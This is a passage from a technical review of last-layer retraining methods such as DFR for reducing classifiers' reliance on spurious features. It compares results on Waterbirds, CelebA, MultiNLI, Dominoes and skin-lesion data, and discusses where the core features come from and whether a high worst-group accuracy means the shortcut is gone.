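Accuracy doesn't reliably rise with group balance in these experiments. Even the random choice scored 80.2% on CelebA, 6.5 points above class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, although its results varied by about as much between runs. LaBonte and colleagues took this as a sign that the particular examples matter, not just their groups. But they tuned the number of examples and the learning rate on group-labeled validation data, which they didn't do for class-balanced retraining. A short, carefully tuned adjustment of the old weights may account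 for some of the difference.

The MultiNLI results support that suspicion. After finetuning on the final network's highest-loss examples, the last layer classified only 0.2% of them correctly, yet worst-group accuracy rose to 72.2%. The improvement therefore didn't come from learning to classify the selected examples correctly. LaBonte and colleagues concluded that a last layer can't fit such examples without new features.

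### Finding the shortcut automatically

Another option is to generate the group labels. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in text and write each one as a short program that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, then had a language model edit each pattern out of sample texts while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they counted the pattern as a shortcut the classifier used. They then ran the programs over the training set to get groups for DFR.

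On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with these groups, the same as with hand-made labels for the demographic groups each comment mentions. In classifiers trained on MultiNLI, the procedure found the negation shortcut with no prior information about it. It confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns and that RoBERTa, a related language model, used six.

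The sentiment experiment is the most direct evidence of where DFR's gain comes from. Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns in film reviews that correlated with the label, but none that the classifier used, and balancing the data on those patterns didn't help. If DFR worked simply by refitting the last layer on cleaner data, it should have helped there too.

Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) use hard examples differently in *HSFM*. They find the validation examples with the highest loss in each class, then adjust the feature vectors of a class-balanced set of training examples so that a last layer trained on the adjusted vectors does better on those hard examples. They use the adjusted vectors only to train the layer. At test time, the network applies the layer to unadjusted frozen features, so any gain in worst-group accuracy still shows that those features contained the necessary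 information.

### The "free lunch" and its re-examination

The most puzzling result required no group labels, tuning or extra data. LaBonte and colleagues split a dataset at random, trained a network on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer on the other 5%. Both stages used class-balanced batches, and both parts of the data had the same group imbalance. The retrained network still did better than one trained on the whole dataset, an improvement they called a "free lunch".

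| Data | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training set | ERM on everything | 72.6% | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| Training set | ERM on 95%, refit on 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| Training set and half of validation set | ERM on everything | 81.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| Training set and half of validation set | ERM on 95%, refit on 5% | 83.1% | 71.3% | 65.6% |

Among these benchmarks, only CelebA shows a clear gain. The 77.4% that LaBonte and colleagues report for Waterbirds is the best result from four split sizes, and at the 95/5 split there was no improvement on the training set. The largest gain was on CivilComments, from 60.2% to 80.7%. If refitting on equally skewed data can produce such a gain, last-layer retraining can't work only by moving weight off the shortcut in response to balanced data.

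*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tried to explain why retraining without group labels can improve worst-group accuracy. Its original hypothesis was that neural collapse pulls each class's features toward its majority group, leaving a last layer that suits only the majority. Refitting that layer on held-out features, which don't collapse, would then lead to the widest-margin classifier, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

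In the experiments, the training features did not collapse and the last layer did not reach the widest margin. The margin didn't predict robustness either. Across runs, the correlation between a group's smallest margin on held-out data and its test accuracy was under 0.3 on Waterbirds and about 0.5 on CelebA. Each correlation is based on only three runs, but a strong link should have been easier to see.

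The researchers then tested group balance directly by setting the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the first training run and the refit. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage fixed. The comparison network trained on the first-stage and held-out data together, so the comparison reflected any harm from holding data out of the first stage.

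Retraining produced significant gains only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, and it made results worse when the balance was worse. A last layer refitted at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two worst-group accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. The main pattern also held on both image datasets with a Swin Transformer, which has a very different architecture from a ResNet.

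The two-feature example predicts this, because a refit at the same 95% correlation would produce the same weights again. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the premise that DFR's gain comes from relying less on the shortcut. Every condition has equal classes and uses new examples, so neither class balance nor new data can explain why accuracy depends on the group ratio. But the experiment measures accuracy, not the weights on core and spurious features, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* leaves open how the refit changes those weights.

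The earlier gains then have more ordinary explanations. Class-balanced retraining did well on Waterbirds because bird type and background were already uncorrelated in the validation set. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues used an unusually weak network as their baseline. They had balanced its classes by sampling rare examples repeatedly, which lowers worst-group accuracy when a whole network is trained for a long time on those datasets. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features avoids this drop, so it reached about the same accuracy as a network trained with a better balancing method would have. Automatic feature reweighting works because its weights bring the groups closer to balance.

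This accounts for most of the free lunch, but not all. In one combination of balancing methods on CelebA and two on CivilComments, the refit beat every version of ordinary training by more than a standard deviation. With so many combinations and only three runs of each, these few results could be due to chance or to which examples ended up in the held-out set.

New examples still help by keeping the last layer from relying on memorized details. But unless the groups are also better balanced, refitting on those examples should not change how much the layer uses the shortcut.

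### Are equal groups the best balance?

Equal groups are a convention, and two papers from 2025 looked for better weights.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weights for a simpler case with two classes and no shortcut. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of feature vectors, the rarer class makes up a share π of the examples, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. The usual weight for the rarer class is (1 − π)/π, which makes the two classes count equally. With a squared loss, the weight that equalizes their test errors is

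ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

if δ is less than 2π. Suppose a fifth of the examples belong to the rarer class and there are five examples per feature, so π and δ are both 0.2. The usual weight is 4, but the best one is 7. With unlimited data, δ approaches zero and the extra term disappears. When δ is above 2π, no weight is large enough to equalize the errors.

A plausible reason is that a linear layer with many features can partly fit a heavily weighted example through its noise. The example then affects the boundary less than its weight would suggest. Classes of equal size don't need a correction, because the effect is the same for both.

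Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on CelebA photographs labeled for straight hair, which 21% of the people have. Most of the network's features varied together, so they counted only the three directions that captured 99% of the variance. With 20 examples, the formula gave a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight worked much better for the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the two weights were almost identical, and neither was the best in practice.

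In this theory, weighting also beats discarding examples. In the example with π = δ = 0.2, if the class centers are 4 standard deviations apart, the best weight gives an error of 5.5% in each class, while discarding examples until the classes are equal gives 9.1%. By contrast, DFR on CelebA works better with balanced subsets than with repeated sampling. The theory assumes an exact fit with more examples than features, whereas practical refits often have thousands of features and use gradient descent. When a layer can classify every example correctly, weights lose much of their effect, but discarding examples still works.

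Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, searched for the best weights on the benchmarks themselves. They held out part of the training set, about 10%, trained a network on the rest, and froze its features. Then they repeated four steps:

1. Fit a last layer to the held-out examples using their current weights, which start out equal.
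2. Measure the layer's loss for each group on a separate set with group labels.
3. Estimate how a little more weight on each held-out example would change those losses.
4. Raise the weights that would reduce the losses, giving priority to the groups doing worst, and lower the others.

Step 3 estimates how adding weight to example i would change group g's average loss, using the formula −∇L_gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ. Here ∇ℓᵢ and ∇L_g are the gradients of the example's loss and the group's average loss with respect to the last layer's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that the added weight would help the group. This would take too much computation for a whole network, but it is practical for a regularized last layer, which is small and has a convex loss. Leaving out H lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on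 MultiNLI.

The best weights favored minority groups and reduced the weight of most majority groups, but the group totals stayed uneven, and examples within a group ended up with very different weights. On Waterbirds, one of the most heavily weighted examples was an image of a bird against both land and water. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out class labels, worst-group accuracy barely fell, because the procedure gave almost no weight to mislabeled minority examples, which a group-balanced fit would have given full weight.

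Qiao and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA and 78.5% on MultiNLI, compared with 92.9%, 88.3% and 74.7% for DFR. The MultiNLI score matters most for the argument about learned features, because MultiNLI was the one benchmark where DFR seemed to fall short of Group DRO, which scored 77.7% there in 2019. A last layer on ordinary frozen features can evidently do at least as well as Group DRO, so DFR's 3-point shortfall came from how it fitted the layer, not from a limit of the features. The 0.8-point lead over Group DRO means little, because Qiao and colleagues slightly changed the settings of the first training run for MultiNLI and took the Group DRO score from earlier work.

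The group-ratio experiment supports the same conclusion. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy declined as the ratio approached 1.0. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* attributes this to the best balance for that dataset being one that leaves the majority groups overrepresented. Holstege and colleagues suggested that a classifier needs negation to judge entailment, which may be part of the reason.

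### Why needing balance doesn't mean the features are missing

Even if a network has already learned to recognize birds, its last layer needs data showing that the label depends on the bird rather than the background. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with 100% correlation, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, so the bird task and the background task had the same images with the same labels. No training method could have determined from those data which feature the researchers wanted, however well the network represented both.

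When the spurious feature and the label are 95% correlated, the minority examples contain the information needed to tell the core feature from the spurious one, but average loss gives those examples little influence. Balancing the data gives them more. The other methods get the same information from sources such as the network's errors, disagreement between two copies of the network, or a few group labels used for tuning. They fall short of DFR mainly on CelebA, where errors and class labels can't reliably separate blond men from blond women.

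A successful refit requires both balanced data and core features that a linear layer can decode. If the features are entangled, a linear layer can't separate them, even with balanced data. If a refit on skewed data fails, the core features may still be there, and refitting on better-balanced data would test this.

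## Where the features come from

A successful refit shows that the core features were decodable, but not that the network learned them from the biased training set. It may have learned them in pretraining. The balanced set may also contribute. It can't change the 2,048 frozen features, but a new last layer can learn to combine them to recognize something the network didn't learn in earlier training. Researchers can measure each source's contribution by leaving it out.

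### Leaving out ImageNet, the benchmark or both

Kirichenko and colleagues ran these controls with a ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the last step, which always uses the group-balanced validation data. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the benchmark | Layers then trained on the balanced set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| yes | yes | last | 92.9% | 88.3% |
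| yes | no | last | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| no | yes | last | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| yes | no | all | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| no | no | all | 35.6% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining matters far more than training on the biased dataset. An ImageNet network with a new last layer, whose feature extractor never trained on Waterbirds, reaches 88.7% worst-group accuracy. That is only 4.2 points below full DFR and 14 points above ordinary training on Waterbirds without a refit. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on Waterbirds scores 6.9% before the refit and 53.9% after it, barely better than guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 4,795 images. The network's mean accuracy was 88.0%, below the 95% that predicting from the background alone would give, so it hadn't learned the shortcut properly either.

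On CelebA, the biased training set matters more. The frozen ImageNet network scores 73.1%, and training it on CelebA before the refit adds 15.2 points. Without ImageNet pretraining, the score is 85.0%, 3.3 points below the full procedure. One likely reason is that CelebA has 162,770 training images. Another is that ImageNet has labels for many kinds of bird but none for hair color.

A high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a network learns core features from biased data, because it can get most of that score without the biased data. CelebA is better evidence, but it lacks a control with an untrained network. Blond hair is largely a matter of color, and Hermann and Lampinen could decode color perfectly from a ResNet-50 with random weights. Random features probably wouldn't reach 85.0%, since even ImageNet features gave only 73.1%, but refitting the last layer of an untrained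 network would show how much of the score depends on training.

### Larger networks

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison with many other networks, refitting the last layer of each before and after the network trained on Waterbirds. For most of them, this training made little or no difference. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, scored 94.0% before it and 94.3% after. Both scores are higher than every ResNet-50 result from 2022 on the benchmark, including Group DRO's.

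Izmailov and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in the larger version of ImageNet. They warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining. A ConvNeXt Large with an extra round of training on standard ImageNet reached 97.2% after training on Waterbirds, so changing the pretraining mattered much more than the benchmark's own training set. Bird labels aren't essential, though. When they compared ways of pretraining a ResNet-50, methods that use no labels did nearly as well as the usual method.

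Training on CelebA improved every network's refitted score. It also made gender harder to decode from many of them, so the biased training run didn't simply strengthen every feature that predicted the label. But the advantage from training on CelebA shrinks as pretraining improves. The largest ConvNeXt scored 88.3% without any training on CelebA, the same score DFR gets from a ResNet-50 trained on it. The best network trained on CelebA reached 92.2%.

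Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of these two datasets, varying the architecture and the pretraining. They found a roughly linear relation between a network's mean accuracy before the refit and its worst-group accuracy after it. Worst-group accuracy before the refit followed mean accuracy much less closely. On Waterbirds, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their mean accuracy. On CelebA, the network with the best original worst-group accuracy, 51%, had a mean accuracy of 95.5%, lower than the largest ConvNeXt's 96.2%.

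The two-feature example suggests why mean accuracy is informative. Halving the standard deviation of the noise in the core feature, from 2 to 1, raises the mean accuracy of the best classifier for the 95% data only from 95.0% to 96.0%, but it raises accuracy after a balanced refit from 69.1% to 84.1%. The shortcut alone classifies 95% of examples correctly, so a classifier can do better only by using the core feature. A small gain in mean accuracy can therefore reflect a large improvement in that feature.

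This relation does not establish where the features came from, because better pretraining would raise both scores even if the network learned nothing new about the core feature from the benchmark. The relation also did not hold for a set of chest X-rays, where refitting often brought little improvement.

### Sentence pairs

Izmailov and colleagues tested BERT and DeBERTa, a later language model of the same general kind, on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy after a refit. Guessing among the three classes would score about 33%.

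| Network | Not trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Pretrained BERT is barely better than guessing until it trains on MultiNLI, so the biased training set clearly contributed to the features. But it wasn't enough on its own, since a BERT-Base that started from random weights and trained only on MultiNLI reached just 45.4% after the refit. That network had learned the shortcut very well. A linear layer could tell whether a pair contained a negation word with a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 83.6% for the pretrained version. The choice of pretraining text mattered much less than whether the model was pretrained at all, since a BERT pretrained on multilingual Wikipedia scored 72.0%.

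MultiNLI is thus the best of the three benchmarks for showing that biased training makes core features more decodable, but it is less clear how much the network learned about meaning. BERT's last layer receives a single summary vector for each sentence pair, and pretraining may leave useful information elsewhere in the network. Training on MultiNLI could then work partly by moving that information into the summary vector. This still counts as learning in the sense of making a feature more decodable, but it is easier than learning from MultiNLI alone what it means for one sentence to follow from another.

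### Six datasets without pretraining

The 2022 controls did not settle whether last-layer retraining can perform as well as Group DRO when neither method starts with pretrained features. *Deep Attention Reweighting* tested this in May 2026 with ResNet-18s trained from random weights. For each dataset, DFR fit the last layer on a balanced set of 1,000 images, and the other methods added those images to their training data.

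| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Digits stacked on photos, ten classes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| SpuCo Animals (animals on backgrounds) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Spawrious (AI-generated dogs in scenes) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars (cars with several shortcuts) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% |

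These scores are average accuracies over the minority groups, not worst-group accuracies. The paper also uses its own versions of the datasets, and its Waterbirds has about twice as many training images as the standard one. The scores can therefore be compared with each other but not with those from 2022.

DFR beat Group DRO on CelebA and UrbanCars and trailed it by 0.4 to 3.4 points on the other four. So ImageNet features alone don't explain why the two methods perform similarly. The largest shortfall was on Waterbirds, which fits the earlier evidence that a network learns relatively little about birds from that training set.

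### What the balanced set can teach alone

The bottom two rows of the ResNet-50 controls table use no biased data. A network trained from random weights on only balanced data scored 35.6% on Waterbirds, worse than guessing. On CelebA it scored 77.8%, even though the balanced set has just 728 photographs. That is better than a new last layer on frozen ImageNet features, so hair color must be quite easy to learn.

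Training every layer on the balanced set for ten passes, starting from ImageNet weights, gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. DFR scores 3.6 and 3.9 points higher, so by this comparison the biased training set adds about 4 points on each benchmark, much less than the 15.2 points it seemed to add on CelebA.

In DFR on CelebA, the balanced photographs never affect the feature extractor, so the 15.2-point improvement over frozen ImageNet features must come from training on the biased data. The network therefore learned features useful for recognizing blond men from that data. The 3.9-point figure measures how much worse the classifier would be if the whole network were trained on the balanced photographs instead of the biased data. The network could have learned from 728 balanced photographs much of what it learned from 162,770 biased ones.

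Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained more than the last layer of a network already trained on the benchmark. If the network computes the core features but loses them just before the last layer, retraining a few more layers could recover them.

| Layers retrained on the balanced set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
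| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

Retraining more layers never helped. This fits the view that a linear layer can already decode most of the information the network has about the core feature, but it isn't strong evidence. The retrained layers start from scratch, so each additional one discards something the network had learned and has to relearn it from a few hundred examples. This loss could hide any benefit from a more flexible classifier.

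Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, describe a similar problem even when layers start from their pretrained weights. Tuning more of a network on a small dataset can make it lose information from pretraining. They found that the best layers to tune depend on what has changed in the data. For corrupted images, for instance, tuning only the first few layers works best. *Deep Attention Reweighting*, however, found a modest benefit from retraining the last convolutional layer along with the classifier on 1,000 balanced images from SpuCo Animals.

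### Training without the minority groups

In a stricter test of the biased data, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks without the minority groups, whose examples contradict the shortcut, then refitted the last layer on group-balanced training data that included them. The bottom row of the table gives the scores of pretrained networks that never trained on the benchmark. The MultiNLI score is from Izmailov and colleagues.

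| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No minority groups, before refit | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% |
| No minority groups, after refit | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% |
| No benchmark training, after refit | 88.7% | 73.1% | 37.4% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from the refitted scores that networks can learn core features well without seeing any minority examples. This is more surprising for some datasets than for others, because removing the minority groups doesn't always make the core feature unnecessary.

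In CelebA, only the blond men are missing, so a network still has to learn about hair to tell 22,880 blond women from 71,629 non-blond women. The 89.0% result is good evidence that features learned largely from women's hair also work for men, but it isn't good evidence that a network learns a core feature it doesn't need. MultiNLI is similar because most of its sentence pairs contain no negation word, so the network has to classify them by other means.

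Removing both minority groups from Waterbirds makes the background predict the label perfectly, so the network can predict the label without learning about birds. After refitting, it scores only 1.2 points higher than a network that had not trained on Waterbirds before its own refit. The two refits used different amounts of data, so even this difference may not come from the features.

The most extreme result came from CivilComments. With the minority groups removed, every toxic comment in the training set mentioned one of the listed demographic groups and no other comment did, so the network could classify the training comments from those mentions alone. Worst-group accuracy was 8.4% before the refit and 66.5% after it, compared with 70.1% for standard DFR. But the network was a pretrained BERT, and without a score for BERT before it was trained on the comments, it is unclear how much it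 learned from them.

### Stacked images and the need for a control

Training from scratch on artificial images rules out pretraining as the source of the features. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Dominoes, stacked images of the kind Shah's group had used to show that networks ignore complex features. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which serves as the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label. Depending on the version, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

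In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-20s from random weights on images in which the digit in the top half agreed with the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The researchers then fitted a new last layer to balanced images to see how well it could decode the bottom half of each image.

A high score in this test could still be misleading, so the researchers added a control. They trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer on whole images. The network saw no bottom halves in its first training run, so it couldn't have learned features specific to them.

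| Bottom half | Control trained on top digits only | Decoded after training at 100% | Decoded after training at 95% or 99% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% | above the control |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same as the control | above the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | about the same as the control | above the control |

The control for coats and dresses shows that a high probe score alone is weak evidence that a network learned a feature from its training images. A linear layer distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy using features from a network trained only to distinguish 0 from 1. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so filters that detect the strokes of a digit probably also respond to the outline of a coat. Without the control, a decoded score in the low nineties at 100% correlation would look like good evidence that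 the network had learned about clothes from the paired images.

At 100% correlation, only the pairs of digits give such evidence. The error rate for decoding the bottom digit fell from about 8% in the control to 1%, so the network learned something about 7s and 9s even though its predictions ignored them. For cars and trucks, the decoded score was low, and training on the paired images did no better than training on digits alone. Last-layer retraining can't repair that network, because its features contain too little information about the photograph.

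The results are much better at 95% and 99%, where decoded accuracy beat the control for all three kinds of image and nearly matched that of a network trained on the bottom half alone. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary training on biased data can teach core features, because the networks had no pretraining and the control rules out simple transfer from the shortcut.

### Why a perfect shortcut is different

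Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) offer an explanation for the difference between 99% and 100% in *Complexity Matters*. If one part of a two-class network has already learned the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples, the best that part can do is assign probability λ to the class the shortcut indicates.

With the usual loss, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to one minus the probability of its correct class. A majority example therefore contributes 1 − λ, and a minority example contributes λ. Weighting these by the share of each kind of example gives

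λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

If the shortcut were unrelated to the label, λ would be ½ and the total would also be ½. Learning the shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 at 95% correlation, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. A network can still learn the core feature at 99% if it trains long enough, but at 100% learning the shortcut eventually removes the gradient for learning anything else.

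Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested this on strings of bits, where they could control each feature's complexity. With a steady supply of new examples, a small network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at 99% correlation. Simpler shortcuts generally slowed it down more, because the network learned them sooner. The formula assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, which was largely true of these small networks but needn't be true in general.

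The formula also applies only after the network has learned the shortcut. This may be why accuracy was high on the pairs of digits at 100%. Telling 7 from 9 isn't much harder than telling 0 from 1, so the network could make progress on both before the gradient vanished, whereas telling cars from trucks takes longer to learn.

Results on colored digits follow a similar pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the ten digits into five classes of two and assigned each class a color, which matched the label in 80% to 100% of the training images. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for five passes over the data, then retrained the last layer on randomly colored digits. The table gives worst-group accuracy and the gradient factor, which is only a rough guide here because Qiu's group derived it for two classes, not five.

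| Correlation | Before refit | After refit | Gradient factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 0.19 |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 0 |

The refitted score barely changes up to 95% correlation, then drops by 11 points at 99.5%. The drop may be because five passes are too few for a network to learn the digits' shapes at a fiftieth of the normal speed.

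The score at 100% correlation was 77.3%, compared with 20% for guessing, but there was no control trained on color alone. Hermann and Lampinen decoded letter shapes well above chance from untrained networks, so some of that 77.3% may not depend on training. Comparing the rows is safer because the network and the refitting procedure were the same throughout. The 16.5-point difference between 80% and 100% correlation therefore most likely comes from what the networks learned in the first training run.

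In all these artificial datasets, the core feature always matches the label, which favors learning it. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) found in *Freeze then Train* that networks learn core features well only when those features are less noisy than the spurious ones. Noise here means the part of the relation between a feature and the label that no model could predict. In Dominoes, the bottom half, which is the core feature, meets this condition at 95% and 99% correlation, because only the top digit sometimes disagrees with the label. At 100%, neither half ever disagrees with the label, so the core feature loses its advantage. In a real dataset with many mislabeled or ambiguous examples, it could lose that advantage at a much lower correlation.

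## Whether a high worst-group score means the shortcut is gone

The experiments that varied group balance support the idea that DFR's gain comes from reducing the weight on the spurious feature, but they measured only accuracy. A network can be accurate in every group and still change its predictions when the background changes.

### Accuracy, dependence and encoding

Worst-group accuracy doesn't directly measure whether a network's predictions depend on the spurious feature, or whether a classifier can recover the spurious feature from the network's frozen features.

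In the two-feature example, suppose the noise in the core feature c has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the refitted classifier predicts +1 when c + 0.3s > 0. It is right 99.5% of the time when s agrees with the label and 91.9% of the time when s disagrees. That worst-group accuracy is close to DFR's on Waterbirds, yet flipping s would change 7.6% of the predictions. The remaining dependence on s would do more harm if the cue were stronger than those in the benchmark. If s were −3 instead of −1, accuracy on examples with y = +1 would fall to 57.9%.

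Setting the weight on s to zero would end the classifier's dependence on s and give 97.7% accuracy in every group. The features would still encode s perfectly, because s would still be one of the last layer's two inputs.

### Units that respond to both features

Setting a last-layer weight to zero doesn't always remove only the background. Suppose a unit outputs u = b + g, where b measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird and g measures how much the background looks like water. As with the entangled output h = c + 1.47s, any weight on this unit scales both parts together, so a weight of zero, the only one that removes the background, also removes the bird.

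The last layer may be able to separate the bird from the background even if every unit mixes them, as long as the proportions differ between units. If u = b + g and v = b + 2g, where b is the bird signal and g is the background signal, then 2u − v = b, so weights of 2 and −1 recover the bird alone. But if each unit also has independent noise with variance σ², the combination has noise variance 5σ². Its L1 penalty is also three times that of a weight of 1 on a unit that responds only to the bird. A fit to a few hundred balanced examples may therefore do better by keeping some of the background.

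Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, found this kind of mixing in several pretrained networks' features for Waterbirds images. They could not easily remove the spurious features, even with full knowledge of them. They then trained a linear autoencoder, which maps the features to new coordinates and back, to separate core, spurious and other information. Removing the spurious coordinates significantly improved worst-group accuracy. Because the autoencoder is linear, a suitable linear layer could probably undo some of the mixing too.

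Removal can also go too far. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tested three methods for deleting the directions in feature space that reveal the background. Afterwards, the classifiers did much worse on common images, such as landbirds on land, than on minority images. In one case, the classifier used a water background as evidence for a landbird, the reverse of the original shortcut. The paper suggests this happened because the features were mixed. Its own method estimates the bird and background directions together, and the resulting classifier seemed to rely mainly on the bird.

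### Skin lesions with colored patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether a medical image classifier still relied on a shortcut after DFR. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using 1,914 malignant and 14,445 benign images. Colored patches were visible on the patient's skin in 46% of the benign images but in none of the malignant training images, so they added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets. They then refitted the last layer on balanced validation data with 60 images per group.

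| Lesion | Patch | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Benign | no | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign | yes | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant | no | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant | yes | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before DFR. The usual definition takes whichever group has the lowest accuracy when the model is evaluated. After DFR, that group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%. DFR moved many of the errors from malignant lesions to benign ones.

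The fall from 94.3% to 77.7% is not good evidence that the network still uses the patch. Among training images without a patch, benign lesions outnumbered malignant ones by about four to one, while the balanced set has equal numbers. The refitted layer should therefore classify more of these lesions as malignant, even if it does not use patches at all.

The accuracies on images with patches are harder to explain. If the network treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but before DFR it did about equally well on both. After DFR, it did much better on images with patches in both classes. The added patches may look different from the real ones, in which case the last layer could have learned to treat an added patch as a sign of malignancy. The balanced set would then have introduced a new shortcut.

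Le and colleagues also found that DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds, leaving roughly 80 and 720 of the 2,048 units in use. They interpret this as DFR discarding irrelevant features. But a zero weight doesn't show that a feature is spurious, because the L1 penalty also removes units that are redundant or that reduce the loss too little to offset the penalty.

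They plotted activation maps, which show where in an image each unit is most active. Some units with zero weight were most active on patches or the edges of the image and mostly did not respond to the lesion. Some units with large weights were most active on the lesion even when a patch was present. But DFR also kept units that were most active on the lesion in images without a patch and on the patch in images with one.

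Units that switch in this way are worse for a linear layer than the sum u = b + g. When a patch is present, such a unit carries little information about the lesion. Another unit could cancel the response to the patch, but that would not restore the missing information.

Le and colleagues conclude, for their skin dataset only, that DFR improves accuracy without removing every spurious correlation. They suggest this may be because logistic regression is poor at selecting the units that respond only to lesions, or because ordinary training didn't learn the core features well enough. They also say the activation maps may be inaccurate.

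That doubt is reasonable. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that methods for highlighting influential parts of an input can indicate that a model relies on a spurious signal when it doesn't. Le and colleagues also show only a few example images and units, so their study establishes that mixed units exist but not how much they affect predictions.

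### Measuring dependence by swapping parts of the image

A more direct test is to change the spurious part of an image and measure how much the output changes. *Deep Attention Reweighting* did this in May 2026 with its ten-class version of Dominoes, where the digit matched the photograph's label in 95% of the training images. Because the digit and the photograph occupy separate halves, researchers can replace either one with the same half of another image without changing the other.

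Let F(x) be the network's output for image x. The effect of the core part is

E_core = ‖F(x) − F(x with a different photograph)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes across the outputs. E_spu is the same quantity for a different digit. The core effect percentage is the average of

100 × E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

over the images. If changing the photograph shifts the outputs by 3 in total and changing the digit shifts them by 1, the image scores 75%.

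The table gives this score for several networks, all trained from random weights. It also shows how much of the Grad-CAM heatmap for a prediction falls on the photograph's half of the image. Grad-CAM estimates which regions of the image influence a prediction.

| Network | Core effect percentage | Heatmap on photograph |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained with digits unrelated to the label | 95.6% | 91.0% |
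| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| DFR | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2% | 95.8% |

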